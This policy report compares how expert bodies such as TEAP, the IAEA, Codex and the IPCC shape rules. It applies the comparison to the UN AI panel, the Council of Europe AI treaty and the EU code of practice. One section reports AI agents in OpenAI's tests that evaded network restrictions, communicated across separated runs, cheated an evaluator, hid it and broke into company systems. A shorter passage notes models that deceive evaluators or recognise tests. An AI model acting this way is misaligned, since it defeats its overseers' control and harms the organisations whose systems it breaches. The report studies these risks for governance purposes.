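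An adjustment can change the quantities and dates for a listed chemical but cannot add a new one. To control hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but don't damage the ozone layer, the parties needed an amendment. They adopted it in Kigali in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019 for the countries that had ratified it. Parties to an AI treaty with an adjustment clause could likewise raise or lower a threshold for training compute. If they later decided that the compute used to run a model mattered more, they would probably need an amendment, unless the original text had listed both.

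The Protocol also has a Multilateral Fund, created in 1990, which pays the extra costs that developing countries face in complying with its limits. By early 2004 the fund had disbursed more than 1.3 billion dollars. TEAP estimates how much the fund will need for each three-year period, so the same experts work on both the restrictions and what countries need to comply with them. A compute group with a mandate for both limits and access could do the same.

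### Committees that follow a draft: the IAEA

The IAEA's experts work on the wording of rules from the start. Five standing committees cover nuclear installations, radiation, transport, waste, and emergency preparedness. Their members are mostly senior regulators nominated by member states, so they are closer to government experts than to the independent experts on TEAP. The Director General appoints the members of a Commission on Safety Standards, which oversees the committees and checks that the standards are consistent with each other.

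Work on a standard begins with an outline that explains why the document is necessary, what it will cover and how it relates to existing standards. Once the relevant committees and the commission approve the outline, IAEA staff and outside specialists write a draft, which the committees review. Member states then normally have 120 days to comment. The staff revise the draft, explain how they dealt with the comments, and send it back to the committees and the commission. The Director General can issue a guide, but a set of requirements needs the approval of the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, as Morse and colleagues note in their proposal for the UN panel.

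This gives the future users of a standard several chances to find mistakes. A regulator who will inspect reactors can object to a sentence that nobody could enforce. Users can also raise problems with the scope at the outline stage, before anyone has spent two years on the text.

Revising rules through standing expert groups can take years. After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, the IAEA reviewed its requirements and found that some needed strengthening but none needed fundamental change. Its Board approved the revisions in 2015, four years after the accident, and the IAEA published them in 2016.

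The IAEA's standards bind its own operations and the projects it assists. Otherwise, states choose whether to adopt them, usually through national law or licence conditions. Non-binding standards can still become compulsory, as the rules on transporting radioactive material did. The UN's model rules on dangerous goods incorporate them, and so do the international shipping and aviation codes, which are binding on states and carriers.

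Experts could not bring about a treaty change that governments did not want, even after a major accident. Switzerland proposed to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety so that older reactors would also have to meet stricter safety objectives. A conference in February 2015 failed to reach consensus on the amendment and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

### Safe levels and political votes: Codex

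The Codex Alimentarius Commission relies on scientific committees to assess what is safe and on government delegates to decide what to allow. The best known of the scientific committees is the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which has worked since 1956 and is made up of independent experts chosen by the UN's food and health agencies. Committees of government delegates then write the standards in a procedure of up to eight steps, with two rounds of comments, and the full commission adopts them.

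JECFA's main product is the acceptable daily intake, the amount of a substance that a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk. The experts usually find the highest dose that caused no harm in a study and divide it by a safety factor. For ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner, JECFA started in 2004 from a dose of 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, which had produced no effect in human volunteers. It divided this dose by 50 and rounded the result down to 1 microgram per kilogram, so a person weighing 60 kilograms could eat 60 micrograms a day. From this limit the experts worked out how much could safely remain in meat, such as 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle.

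Governments took eight years to turn this into a standard. The EU and China opposed it. The EU's food safety authority also challenged the science because the human study had only six volunteers, and concluded in 2009 that the data could not support an acceptable daily intake. JECFA examined the drug again and kept its figure. In July 2012 the commission adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with 7 abstentions.

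Codex standards are voluntary, but a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement gives them legal weight. Food safety rules that conform to them count as lawful, while a country that wants stricter rules must justify them scientifically. This probably made the fight over ractopamine harder, because governments were voting on a rule that exporters might later use against them. The EU and China kept their bans after losing the vote.

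For AI, the separation is most useful where experts can measure something and governments must decide how much of it to accept. For example, engineers could report how often a face recognition system misidentifies people in different groups, and a committee of governments could set the highest acceptable rate. The ractopamine case suggests that this separation protects the experts' number but doesn't prevent a dispute, because governments that object to the practice itself will also attack the measurement.

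### Assessment without rules: the IPCC

The IPCC is an intergovernmental body whose 195 member governments elect a bureau of scientists. The bureau selects authors from candidates nominated by governments and observer organisations. Governments also help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while the experts remain responsible for the evidence and the text of the full report, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains. A full assessment cycle takes six to seven years.

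Governments approve the summary line by line. Delegates propose changes, and the authors can refuse any wording that the underlying report does not support. All governments present must accept the final wording. They accept the full report without negotiating its text.

Government approval gives the summary unusual authority, since no government can easily dismiss a sentence it has approved. But governments can also use the procedure to remove information. In Berlin in April 2014, they removed several figures that grouped countries by income from the summary on cutting emissions, because some feared the groupings would influence the negotiation of a climate treaty. The figures remained in the full report, which far fewer politicians read. The Council on Foreign Relations says approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

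Even an approved report does not oblige negotiators to do anything. In 2015 governments at the Paris climate conference invited the IPCC to report on the effects of warming of 1.5°C. The IPCC delivered the report in October 2018, and every government, including the American and Saudi ones, approved the summary. Two months later, at the next climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the text "welcome" the report, so the conference welcomed only its timely completion.

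The IPCC writes no rules, except that a separate task force writes methods for calculating a country's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2018 governments required all parties to the Paris Agreement to use the task force's 2006 guidelines. This was fairly easy because the guidelines already existed and many countries used them. Standard methods for testing AI models could become binding in the same way, without a treaty committee having to write them.

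### What connects experts to drafters

The four systems turn expert work into rules in several ways, and a group could use more than one. The fastest is for the drafting body to ask the experts a question, as with the Montreal exemptions. This works if the body asks something narrow, sets the criteria in advance and has a deadline for its decision. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin similarly suggested in 2004 that other treaties settle the details of reporting and review before the first requests arrive. An AI conference of the parties could ask a frontier safety group whether a developer's tests met a fixed standard, but it would need to say beforehand what the group should answer if the developer withheld evidence.

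Reviewing drafts, as the IAEA committees do, works well for questions of wording. Lawyers, engineers and regulators all need to review a definition of remote biometric identification more than once, because a change that solves a legal problem may bring an unintended technology under the rule. A surveillance and rights group would therefore want to take part from the outline onwards. If it saw the text only near the end, it would have to ask diplomats to reopen compromises.

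Experts can also propose changes to a list or annex. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties to the Montreal Protocol have revised their tables of permitted industrial uses of ozone-depleting chemicals several times on TEAP's advice. The parties also keep a list of approved technologies for destroying these chemicals. In 2026 TEAP assessed a new technology submitted by Canada, which uses an electric arc and steam. TEAP checked whether it destroyed more than 99.99 per cent of each chemical tested, as the criteria require, and recommended adding it to the list for the types of chemical on which Canada had supplied data. It made no recommendation on the other types that Canada said it had tested. The parties make the final decision.

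This last procedure seems to fit compute thresholds and approved test methods best, but it requires the treaty to include an annex and an amendment rule from the start. Without them, each update would need the agreement of all parties or another round of ratification.

An assessment such as the IPCC's requires the least of governments, which also makes it the easiest to ignore. The UN panel on AI is closest to this model, though it reports every year and no government approves its summary. It could still influence how rules are drafted if its reports contained definitions or methods that other bodies wanted to copy. Participants at a February 2026 meeting of diplomats and experts called the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods a major gap, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026).

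### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most obvious difference is that AI changes faster. Methyl bromide did not change between 2005 and 2025, and the committee's knowledge of it only grew. The 2007 adjustment took at least 14 months from proposal to entry into force. At the pace the UN panel estimates, the software tasks that AI agents can handle would grow by a factor of about 4 to 11 in that time. Codex needed eight years for ractopamine, and any AI test written at the start of such a period would have become useless by the end.

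A treaty could shorten these times by letting experts update technical methods within limits set by governments, which would have a right to object. In an emergency, the Montreal Protocol already lets a country get permission to use a controlled chemical without waiting for the yearly calendar. But in most of the delays described here, political agreement took longer than technical review, and faster expert work would not have sped it up.

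Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. TEAP's committees also meet behind closed doors, and Canada gave them confidential data on its destruction technology, but they have an independent check that AI experts lack. Scientists can measure methyl bromide in the air and compare it with the amounts that countries report, which is how they know that some emissions are unaccounted for. No comparable measurement would reveal a dangerous capability that a developer had found in an unreleased model and kept secret. An AI group could therefore give companies the benefit of the doubt for years without anyone noticing.

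It is less clear whether having few developers makes the task harder. A handful of companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, and almost any detailed finding about frontier models would identify one of them. But the Earth Negotiations Bulletin observed that the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals went more smoothly in the concentrated chemical industry than among farmers, who were more numerous and often more vocal. Chemical makers could also sell substitutes, whereas an AI company told to delay a model may have nothing to sell in its place, so its cooperation would be harder to win.

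Rivalry between the United States and China would probably make it hard to use the Montreal Protocol's voting rules in an AI treaty. Under the Protocol's original rule, according to the earlier text kept by the Ozone Secretariat, two-thirds of the parties could adopt an adjustment only if they represented at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power in the same way, the United States could block every change alone, because it holds well over half of the capacity. Under the present rule, which requires separate majorities of developed and developing countries, neither the United States nor China could block a change alone. Both governments would see this before they joined, and they would probably refuse to let other states change limits on a technology they consider vital to their security.

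American and Chinese experts might still work together. American and Soviet seismologists cooperated on detection methods for years before the nuclear test ban of 1996, and in May 2026 the 21 members of the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) included four Americans and two Chinese. Shared technical work is therefore a more realistic starting point for the two countries than a binding adjustment clause, although it would leave the thresholds to slower negotiation.

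## The UN AI panel's seven working groups in their first year

The UN panel has two American and two Chinese members, the most the General Assembly allows from any one country. The American government voted against appointing the panel, but members serve in a personal capacity and don't need their governments' support. After their first meeting in March 2026, the members divided the work among seven working groups, the closest thing to standing expert groups on AI with a worldwide membership. By late September the panel, which has no power to turn its publications into rules, had published a preliminary report and a brief on AI agents that had broken out of a company's tests.

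### What resolution 79/325 allows

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out the panel's mandate. Only three of its 12 paragraphs deal mainly with who the experts are and what they do. The Assembly appoints 40 people for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*.

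The zero draft, from which governments began negotiating in 2025, included separate expert and advisory committees, but they dropped both. The same 40 people therefore choose the topics, assess the evidence, write the report and approve it. This keeps diplomats out of the drafting, but nobody outside the panel has to check a draft before publication. The IPCC and the IAEA both let governments comment on drafts.

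The panel may establish working groups "as needed" and may consult outside experts informally. The Assembly set no number, subject, size or end date for these groups, so the panel could create ones on frontier safety, surveillance and compute without asking any government. But the groups have no authority of their own. Only the full panel publishes, issuing one summary report a year and any thematic briefs it considers necessary.

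The Assembly asked for assessments of existing research, so the groups have no mandate to test models themselves and no right to see a company's data. It also asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", but didn't define when a policy-relevant report becomes prescriptive. In its FAQ, the panel takes the phrase to mean that it will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, which leaves it free to describe options.

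The resolution's preamble limits the panel to non-military subjects. Preambles normally give background, but the panel treats this limit as binding. It left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of malicious uses of chemical and biological technology. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio told governments in June that the panel would still cover cyberattacks, because criminals and terrorists can use the same capabilities.

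A surveillance group could work within this limit, since police forces and companies are civilian and the Assembly did not exclude national security as such. A compute group would find this harder, because the same data centre can serve an army and a university, and a count of a country's chips doesn't distinguish military from civilian use.

### Seven groups in four months

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its report 120 days later, on 1 July. Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June, according to UN Transcripts, that the members had chosen the seven themes together, looking for subjects on which governments would soon have to decide. Each member then ranked the groups and joined the one where they felt most useful. If everyone joined only one, the average group had fewer than six people, about a third as many as in the Oxford design.

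A volunteer in each group served as facilitator, keeping the group on schedule, making sure drafts circulated, and raising problems at a weekly meeting of the whole panel. Facilitators had no extra say over the text, and a colleague often presented the group's work instead. The members agreed unanimously that anyone could read any group's drafts, attend its meetings, and follow its decisions.

In April, less than three months before its deadline, the panel met in person in Madrid. The meeting led to an editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. The group met weekly, made urgent editorial decisions and took on tasks nobody else was doing, and any member could attend. Most of the experts had two or three panel meetings a week. Bengio described the editorial group mainly as a way to save time, but it probably also settled much of the wording, since it made urgent decisions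 close to the deadline.

Open drafts would help three standing groups avoid conflicting definitions. Specialists in model safety and in compute would both need to define a frontier model, and they could easily define it differently. But open drafts only work for material that every member may see, so a frontier safety group would have to keep any confidential test results from developers separate from the shared text.

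Letting members choose their group also has a weakness, because it doesn't add expertise the panel lacks. The Assembly wanted a balance of regions, genders and disciplines, but nobody had to make sure that the 40 members included, say, an engineer who knows how to monitor a data centre. Bengio said the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts, which would help fill such gaps.

### Where frontier safety, surveillance and compute ended up

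No working group is devoted solely to frontier safety, surveillance or compute. The theme names below come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, because the automatic transcript of the briefing garbled some of them.

| Theme of the working group | What its chapter covers on the three subjects |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Tests that models outgrow or recognise; spending on computing power |
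| Societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture | Almost nothing |
| Economic implications | Concentrated control of chips and cloud computing |
| Security, systems and environmental implications | Cyberattacks, deception and loss of control; the energy that computing uses |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Surveillance and privacy, briefly; concentrated computing power as a political risk |
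| Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Personal data that AI companions collect |
| Management, governance and reliability | Evaluation methods and human oversight of AI agents |

Frontier safety is covered best, although the material is spread over at least three chapters. In the full text, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists six reasons why current tests are unreliable. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, many tests have become too easy, and some models can deceive evaluators or recognise that they are being tested. AI agents, which use software tools and work for long periods without supervision, make testing even harder.

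The panel concludes that evaluators must test the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, not just the model. A treaty whose safety duties all applied to "models" would not cover dangers that appear only when a developer connects a model to the internet.

The panel gives surveillance a few sentences in its human rights chapter, reporting that AI lets governments and companies monitor whole populations and that AI's need for data threatens privacy. The rest of the chapter is mostly about persuasion, deepfakes and elections. The panel never discusses face recognition and gives no error rate for any surveillance system, so someone drafting an exception for police use of remote biometric identification would find nothing to base it on. The most useful item for a surveillance group is probably a study of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities,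 from which researchers derived a practical method for assessing effects on human rights.

The panel describes which countries and companies hold computing power, and suggests that coalitions of countries may have to pool money, energy and chips to develop AI at all. It does not discuss limits on compute, such as thresholds. It also uses "verification" to mean checking that an AI system works as intended, while treaty negotiators use the word to mean checking that a party keeps its commitments. Using both meanings in one draft could cause serious confusion.

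### What a drafter could take from the report

The seven domain chapters fill about 18 pages, or roughly two and a half for each group. The panel cites more than 380 references, some of them twice, a small fraction of what an IPCC assessment draws on. Bengio had warned that the first report could not be exhaustive, and the UN panel's preliminary report shows signs of haste. According to its executive summary, more than 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economics chapter, the figure is roughly 60 per cent, covers only the United States and uses 1940 as the base year. A negotiator who read only the summary would come away with an unsupported claim about jobs worldwide.

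Some of the panel's text could still go almost unchanged into draft rules. The panel defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools it has. It also sorts AI models by how open they are, from proprietary models to models that outsiders help develop, and compares how far the developer can prevent misuse. Developers have the most control over proprietary models, though currently not enough, and almost none over a model once anyone can download it. A treaty committee could use this comparison to decide which duties to place on a developer before release, because the developer of a downloadable model could not fulfil duties to monitor it and intervene afterwards.

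The members also went further towards policy advice than their mandate suggests. They wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, argued against banning minors from all generative AI, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists. These statements amount to recommendations, yet the co-chairs declined to make any when they presented the report, so the mandate seems to restrict how the panel phrases its advice more than whether it gives any. Governments had disagreed in June about whether they wanted recommendations, and both sides could find support in the text.

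### A brief on a real incident

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI planned briefs on the environment, child safety and governance instruments, and mentioned space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets as further possibilities. Its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September, was instead about an incident at OpenAI.

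Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

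Researchers had long expected a loss of control to require an AI system with a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it to do so. Bengio said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three had occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it distinguished what had happened from what might follow.

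The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition is the closest the panel has come to treaty language. A drafting body would still have to define "reliably", for example by setting how often an agent may ignore an order to stop during a test before its developer must act.

The brief is also good evidence for keeping a group in place between reports. It appeared less than three months after the incident, whereas appointing the panel had taken five and a half months. Governments that began forming a panel in July would still have been looking for members when the brief came out.

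The panel's evidence came from disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and wider research. The panel could not have investigated for itself, and without the companies' disclosures it would have had much less to assess. It notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is an argument for requiring developers to report incidents to a shared body. But the panel kept to its mandate, describing incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, and leaving governments to choose. A standing group could present alternative treaty clauses in the same way.

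### Consensus and the developers' evidence

Co-chair Maria Ressa told governments in June that the report would show the minimum level of the panel's concern. She said that 40 scientists who have to agree move towards the centre, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She also said that dissent stays visible, because any member can challenge the wording or register that they cannot support it. But the published report doesn't show which points divided the panel, whereas the Montreal Protocol's experts record minority views. The panel's members describe the text as a broad consensus in which nobody has to endorse every point.

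The economics chapter is a better model. The members set out rival forecasts, from a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if AI automates nearly all work. They say experts disagree mainly about how labour markets will absorb AI, even when they assume the same rate of progress. The security chapter has nothing comparable on loss of control, so a negotiator who relied on it would be poorly prepared when another country's expert disputed the risk.

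Consensus may have removed both more and less alarming views, although Ressa's "floor" also implies that it removed mainly the more alarming ones. At the launch of the September brief, panel member Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. She was answering a question about public predictions of human extinction and did not criticise the brief. Bengio said at the same event that experts still disagree about what one can plausibly extrapolate from the evidence. Governments can't tell how much consensus removed from each side.

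The panel acknowledges its dependence on companies. It reports that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety therefore rests largely on developers' goodwill. The panel's own account of frontier models' cyber capabilities also draws on company sources, including Anthropic's announcement of its own security project and an article by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, about working with Anthropic's model.

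Not all the evidence came from developers. The capability trends come mostly from METR and the research group Epoch AI, neither of which builds frontier models. For several of its main points on safety, including the lack of independent testing, the panel cites the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired. That report draws on a wide literature, but governments should not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation. Suspicion about the panel's independence also concerns money. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

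Better procedures inside the panel would fix the problem of hidden dissent but not the shortage of independent evidence, because an assessment of existing research can only be as independent as that research. Fixing the shortage would require governments to give a body the right to test models itself.

### From the panel to a text

The panel presents its yearly report to the Global Dialogue, which, like the panel, has no power to write rules. The closest thing to a drafting task in resolution 79/325 falls to the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, who must hold consultations at which governments agree on "common understandings" on priority areas. The Assembly told them to take into account the summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders, but did not name the panel's reports in that paragraph. The panel still expects its work to feed into the review, but its findings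 may reach the negotiators only in a summary that someone else has written.

The decisions fall on these dates:

- **3 and 4 May 2027:** the second Dialogue meets in New York, with the panel's next yearly report.
- **From September 2027:** the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital policy, with the common understandings as one input. It may then also decide whether to continue the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.
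- **February 2029:** the terms of the panel's current members end.

Under the second of these decisions, the UN General Assembly may reconsider both mandates but does not have to, and it did not specify what happens if it doesn't. The Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue annually and set no end date, contrary to the belief of participants in the Forum for Cooperation on AI that it could meet only once more. It fixed the details of only the 2026 and 2027 meetings. The panel could also remain formally in existence but stop working if nobody appointed new members in 2029.

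Governments could involve the panel in drafting without waiting for the review. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the Assembly, unlike the Dialogue, can open treaty negotiations. In the preliminary report, the panel's members offered to take on new tasks from member states. A government could propose that the Assembly put a narrow question to the panel, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol question their experts. The Assembly might ask which agents a given definition would cover, or what researchers know about face recognition error rates. The panel could answer in a brief, which doesn't need UN approval.

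Some governments want a body with more authority than the panel. On the day the panel published its brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration calling for exploring an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The two documents came within hours of each other, so the panel's findings can hardly have been the main reason for the declaration. The proposed institution would take years to negotiate. Governments that want the 2027 report to cover thresholds or face recognition have much less time, because the panel must finish it before 3 May.

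## How experts took part in drafting the Council of Europe treaty and the EU code

The UN panel has to hope that a drafting body will use its findings, but specialists were much more closely involved in drafting two European texts. Government delegates negotiated the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI from 2022 to 2024, with outside specialists as observers. For the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 13 independent experts wrote the drafts and finished in less than ten months. Both projects depended on voluntary signatures. The Council of Europe wanted the United States to join the treaty, and the code was of little use unless the leading AI companies signed it. Critics blame this dependence for the weakest parts of both texts.

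### Who held the pen at the Council of Europe

The CAHAI did preparatory work for the treaty from 2019 to 2021 but had no power to negotiate. Its members were specialists sent by governments, and researchers, companies and campaign groups took part in its discussions. In December 2020 it concluded that existing law left gaps and that a legal framework was feasible. A year later it listed possible elements of a treaty, including a moratorium or ban on some uses of AI, such as biometric systems that lead to mass surveillance.

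When the CAI took over in 2022, its chair, the Swiss government official Thomas Schneider, wrote the first draft with lawyers from the Council's secretariat, starting from the CAHAI's list. They also prepared the later versions that states negotiated over. The idea of a ban survived in a much softer form, in which each party must assess whether it needs one and may decide that it does not.

Specialists had more control over the treaty's accompanying method for assessing risks and impacts. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London developed an early version for the CAHAI, and the CAI adopted a method based on it in November 2024. The method is not binding, so governments had little reason to fight over its wording.

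The Council's member states, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican, negotiated the treaty, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Representatives of industry, academia and civil society attended as observers. In January 2023 the CAI moved the drafting into a group open only to possible parties to the treaty. Euractiv reported at the time that the United States had asked for this because it did not want outsiders to see its negotiating positions. Observers could still attend the plenary and comment on published drafts, but they could no longer attend the sessions where states negotiated the wording.

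#### Companies and national security

The Council of Europe's draft, published in early 2023, would have applied to both public and private actors. Euractiv reported that the United States then pressed for a treaty limited to public authorities, in which each state could choose whether to cover companies. The EU resisted, and the final text is a compromise. The full obligations apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each state must also address the risks from other companies in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures".

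The declarations recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* show that parties can take very different approaches to private actors. Norway chose to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. Ukraine opted for other appropriate measures, which it did not specify. The EU will apply the treaty to companies through its own AI Act, so the treaty adds few duties for developers there.

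The exemptions for security also grew. The early draft excluded national defence, which the Council of Europe's statute already places outside the organisation's remit. Under the final text, parties also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.

Both changes came after drafting had moved to a closed group without observers. But the governments that wanted a narrower treaty would probably have wanted it with observers present too, and the United States might have walked away from a broader one. The observers mainly lost the chance to answer factual claims as states made them, for example that a duty would be unworkable for small companies. A standing expert group would also be excluded unless the drafting body's rules gave it a seat. Without a seat,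 it would have to get its definitions into the text before the bargaining began, as the CAHAI did with some of its ideas.

### A treaty with one party

In late October 2026 the EU was still the only party to the treaty. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed in its own name.

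Fifteen of the 21 signatories are Council of Europe member states, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The treaty could enter into force if three of them and one more signatory ratified it. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, it would then take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if the four missing ratifications all arrived in December 2026, the treaty would not bind anyone before 1 April 2027.

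The Conference of the Parties will not exist until then. It will consist of government representatives, who may recommend how to interpret the treaty, hold public hearings, help to settle disputes and consider amendments. But an amendment also needs approval by the Committee of Ministers and then acceptance by every party. The treaty has no technical annex, no scientific panel and nothing like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments.

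The remaining option is the CAI's successor, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies. The Committee of Ministers could ask it to write guidance or even a protocol to the treaty, which makes it the most obvious opening for a standing group on surveillance and rights. The group could offer the Steering Committee a definition of remote biometric identification, or a way of measuring error rates, that states could start using before the treaty is in force, though they would not have to.

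### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The EU's legislators added general-purpose AI to the AI Act late in the negotiations and described developers' duties only loosely. Standards bodies normally fill in such details, but they were too slow for the Act's timetable, so the legislators also provided for a code of practice, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. The Act already required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so the code's drafters had to set out what a developer should do to comply.

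The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI within the European Commission, first leaned towards drafting the code in private. Public and political pressure led it to change course, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. It opened the process to all eligible applicants and appointed independent experts to lead the work, including some based in the United States, Canada and Britain. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on 30 September 2024.

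The participants split into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. One of these covered how to identify and assess the risk, another how to reduce it by technical means, and the third how companies should govern it internally. Each group was to meet three times to discuss drafts, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The 13 chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical measures and later became co-chair of the UN panel.

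The pace was very fast for a document of this kind:

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Opening session | 30 September 2024 | |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 45 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 35 days |
| Third draft | March 2025 | About 12 weeks |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | About four months |

The 13 experts received nearly 430 written submissions before the first draft, about 33 per expert. In their opening statement to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs and vice-chairs acknowledged that they had mostly clarified and added detail because they had little time after the first round of feedback. Participants then had until 15 January to respond, a period that included the Christmas holidays. An AI company can assign several lawyers to such a task, while a small charity may have one person who also has other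 work. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even people who praised the process as inclusive saw its speed and technical demands as barriers.

Written feedback on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025. The experts held further discussions after that but published no fourth draft, and the code missed its 2 May deadline by ten weeks. Most participants therefore went more than three months without seeing how the wording was changing, while the final compromises were being made. The EU process began far more openly than the Council of Europe's, but by the end outsiders were in a fairly similar position.

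#### Complaints about industry access

Companies that develop general-purpose models took part in the working groups and also had their own workshops with the drafters, the first on 23 October 2024. The separate workshops made sense because these companies would have to carry out the code and knew the most about how the models worked. But they also gave a few companies an opportunity that the other participants lacked. According to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" and used them to weaken the rules. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code.

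Meta lobbied against the second draft of the code, calling it "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. In Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati accused a few American companies of pressing the Commission to put their interests above the views of 1,000 stakeholders. When the code came out, Dawn reported that EU officials denied industry pressure had watered it down.

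The most specific evidence of dilution concerns outside testing. According to WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation and other groups objected that the third draft retreated from third-party evaluation as the default, defined systemic risk in a way that companies could easily get around, and weakened protection for human rights. Comparing the drafts can reveal such a retreat, but not whether the experts gave in to pressure or became convinced that there were too few qualified evaluators. The experts did not have to give a public reason for each change. Requiring them to do so, as IAEA staff must explain how they dealt with comments, would have made the charge of capture easier to prove or refute.

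The drafters also had a weak bargaining position because the code is voluntary. Every demanding clause gave companies another reason not to sign, and a strict code without signatures would have achieved little. Meta still refused to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

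Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. The code adds no legal obligations but gives signatories a recognised way to show that they meet the existing ones, so Meta, which didn't sign, has to show this by other means. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers, order them to correct problems and fine them. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and one set of questions dealt with independent external evaluation of models. Campaigners thought the code's drafters had backed down on this subject.

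### The EU's standing panel

A temporary team of experts wrote the code. The AI Act also provides for a standing group, the scientific panel of independent experts, but its members were appointed almost 11 months after the code was published, too late to help with the drafting. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

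The panel has 60 members, the legal maximum, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), they may not work for a company that provides AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must come from EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries should have at least one member and may have no more than three, as long as suitable people apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields.

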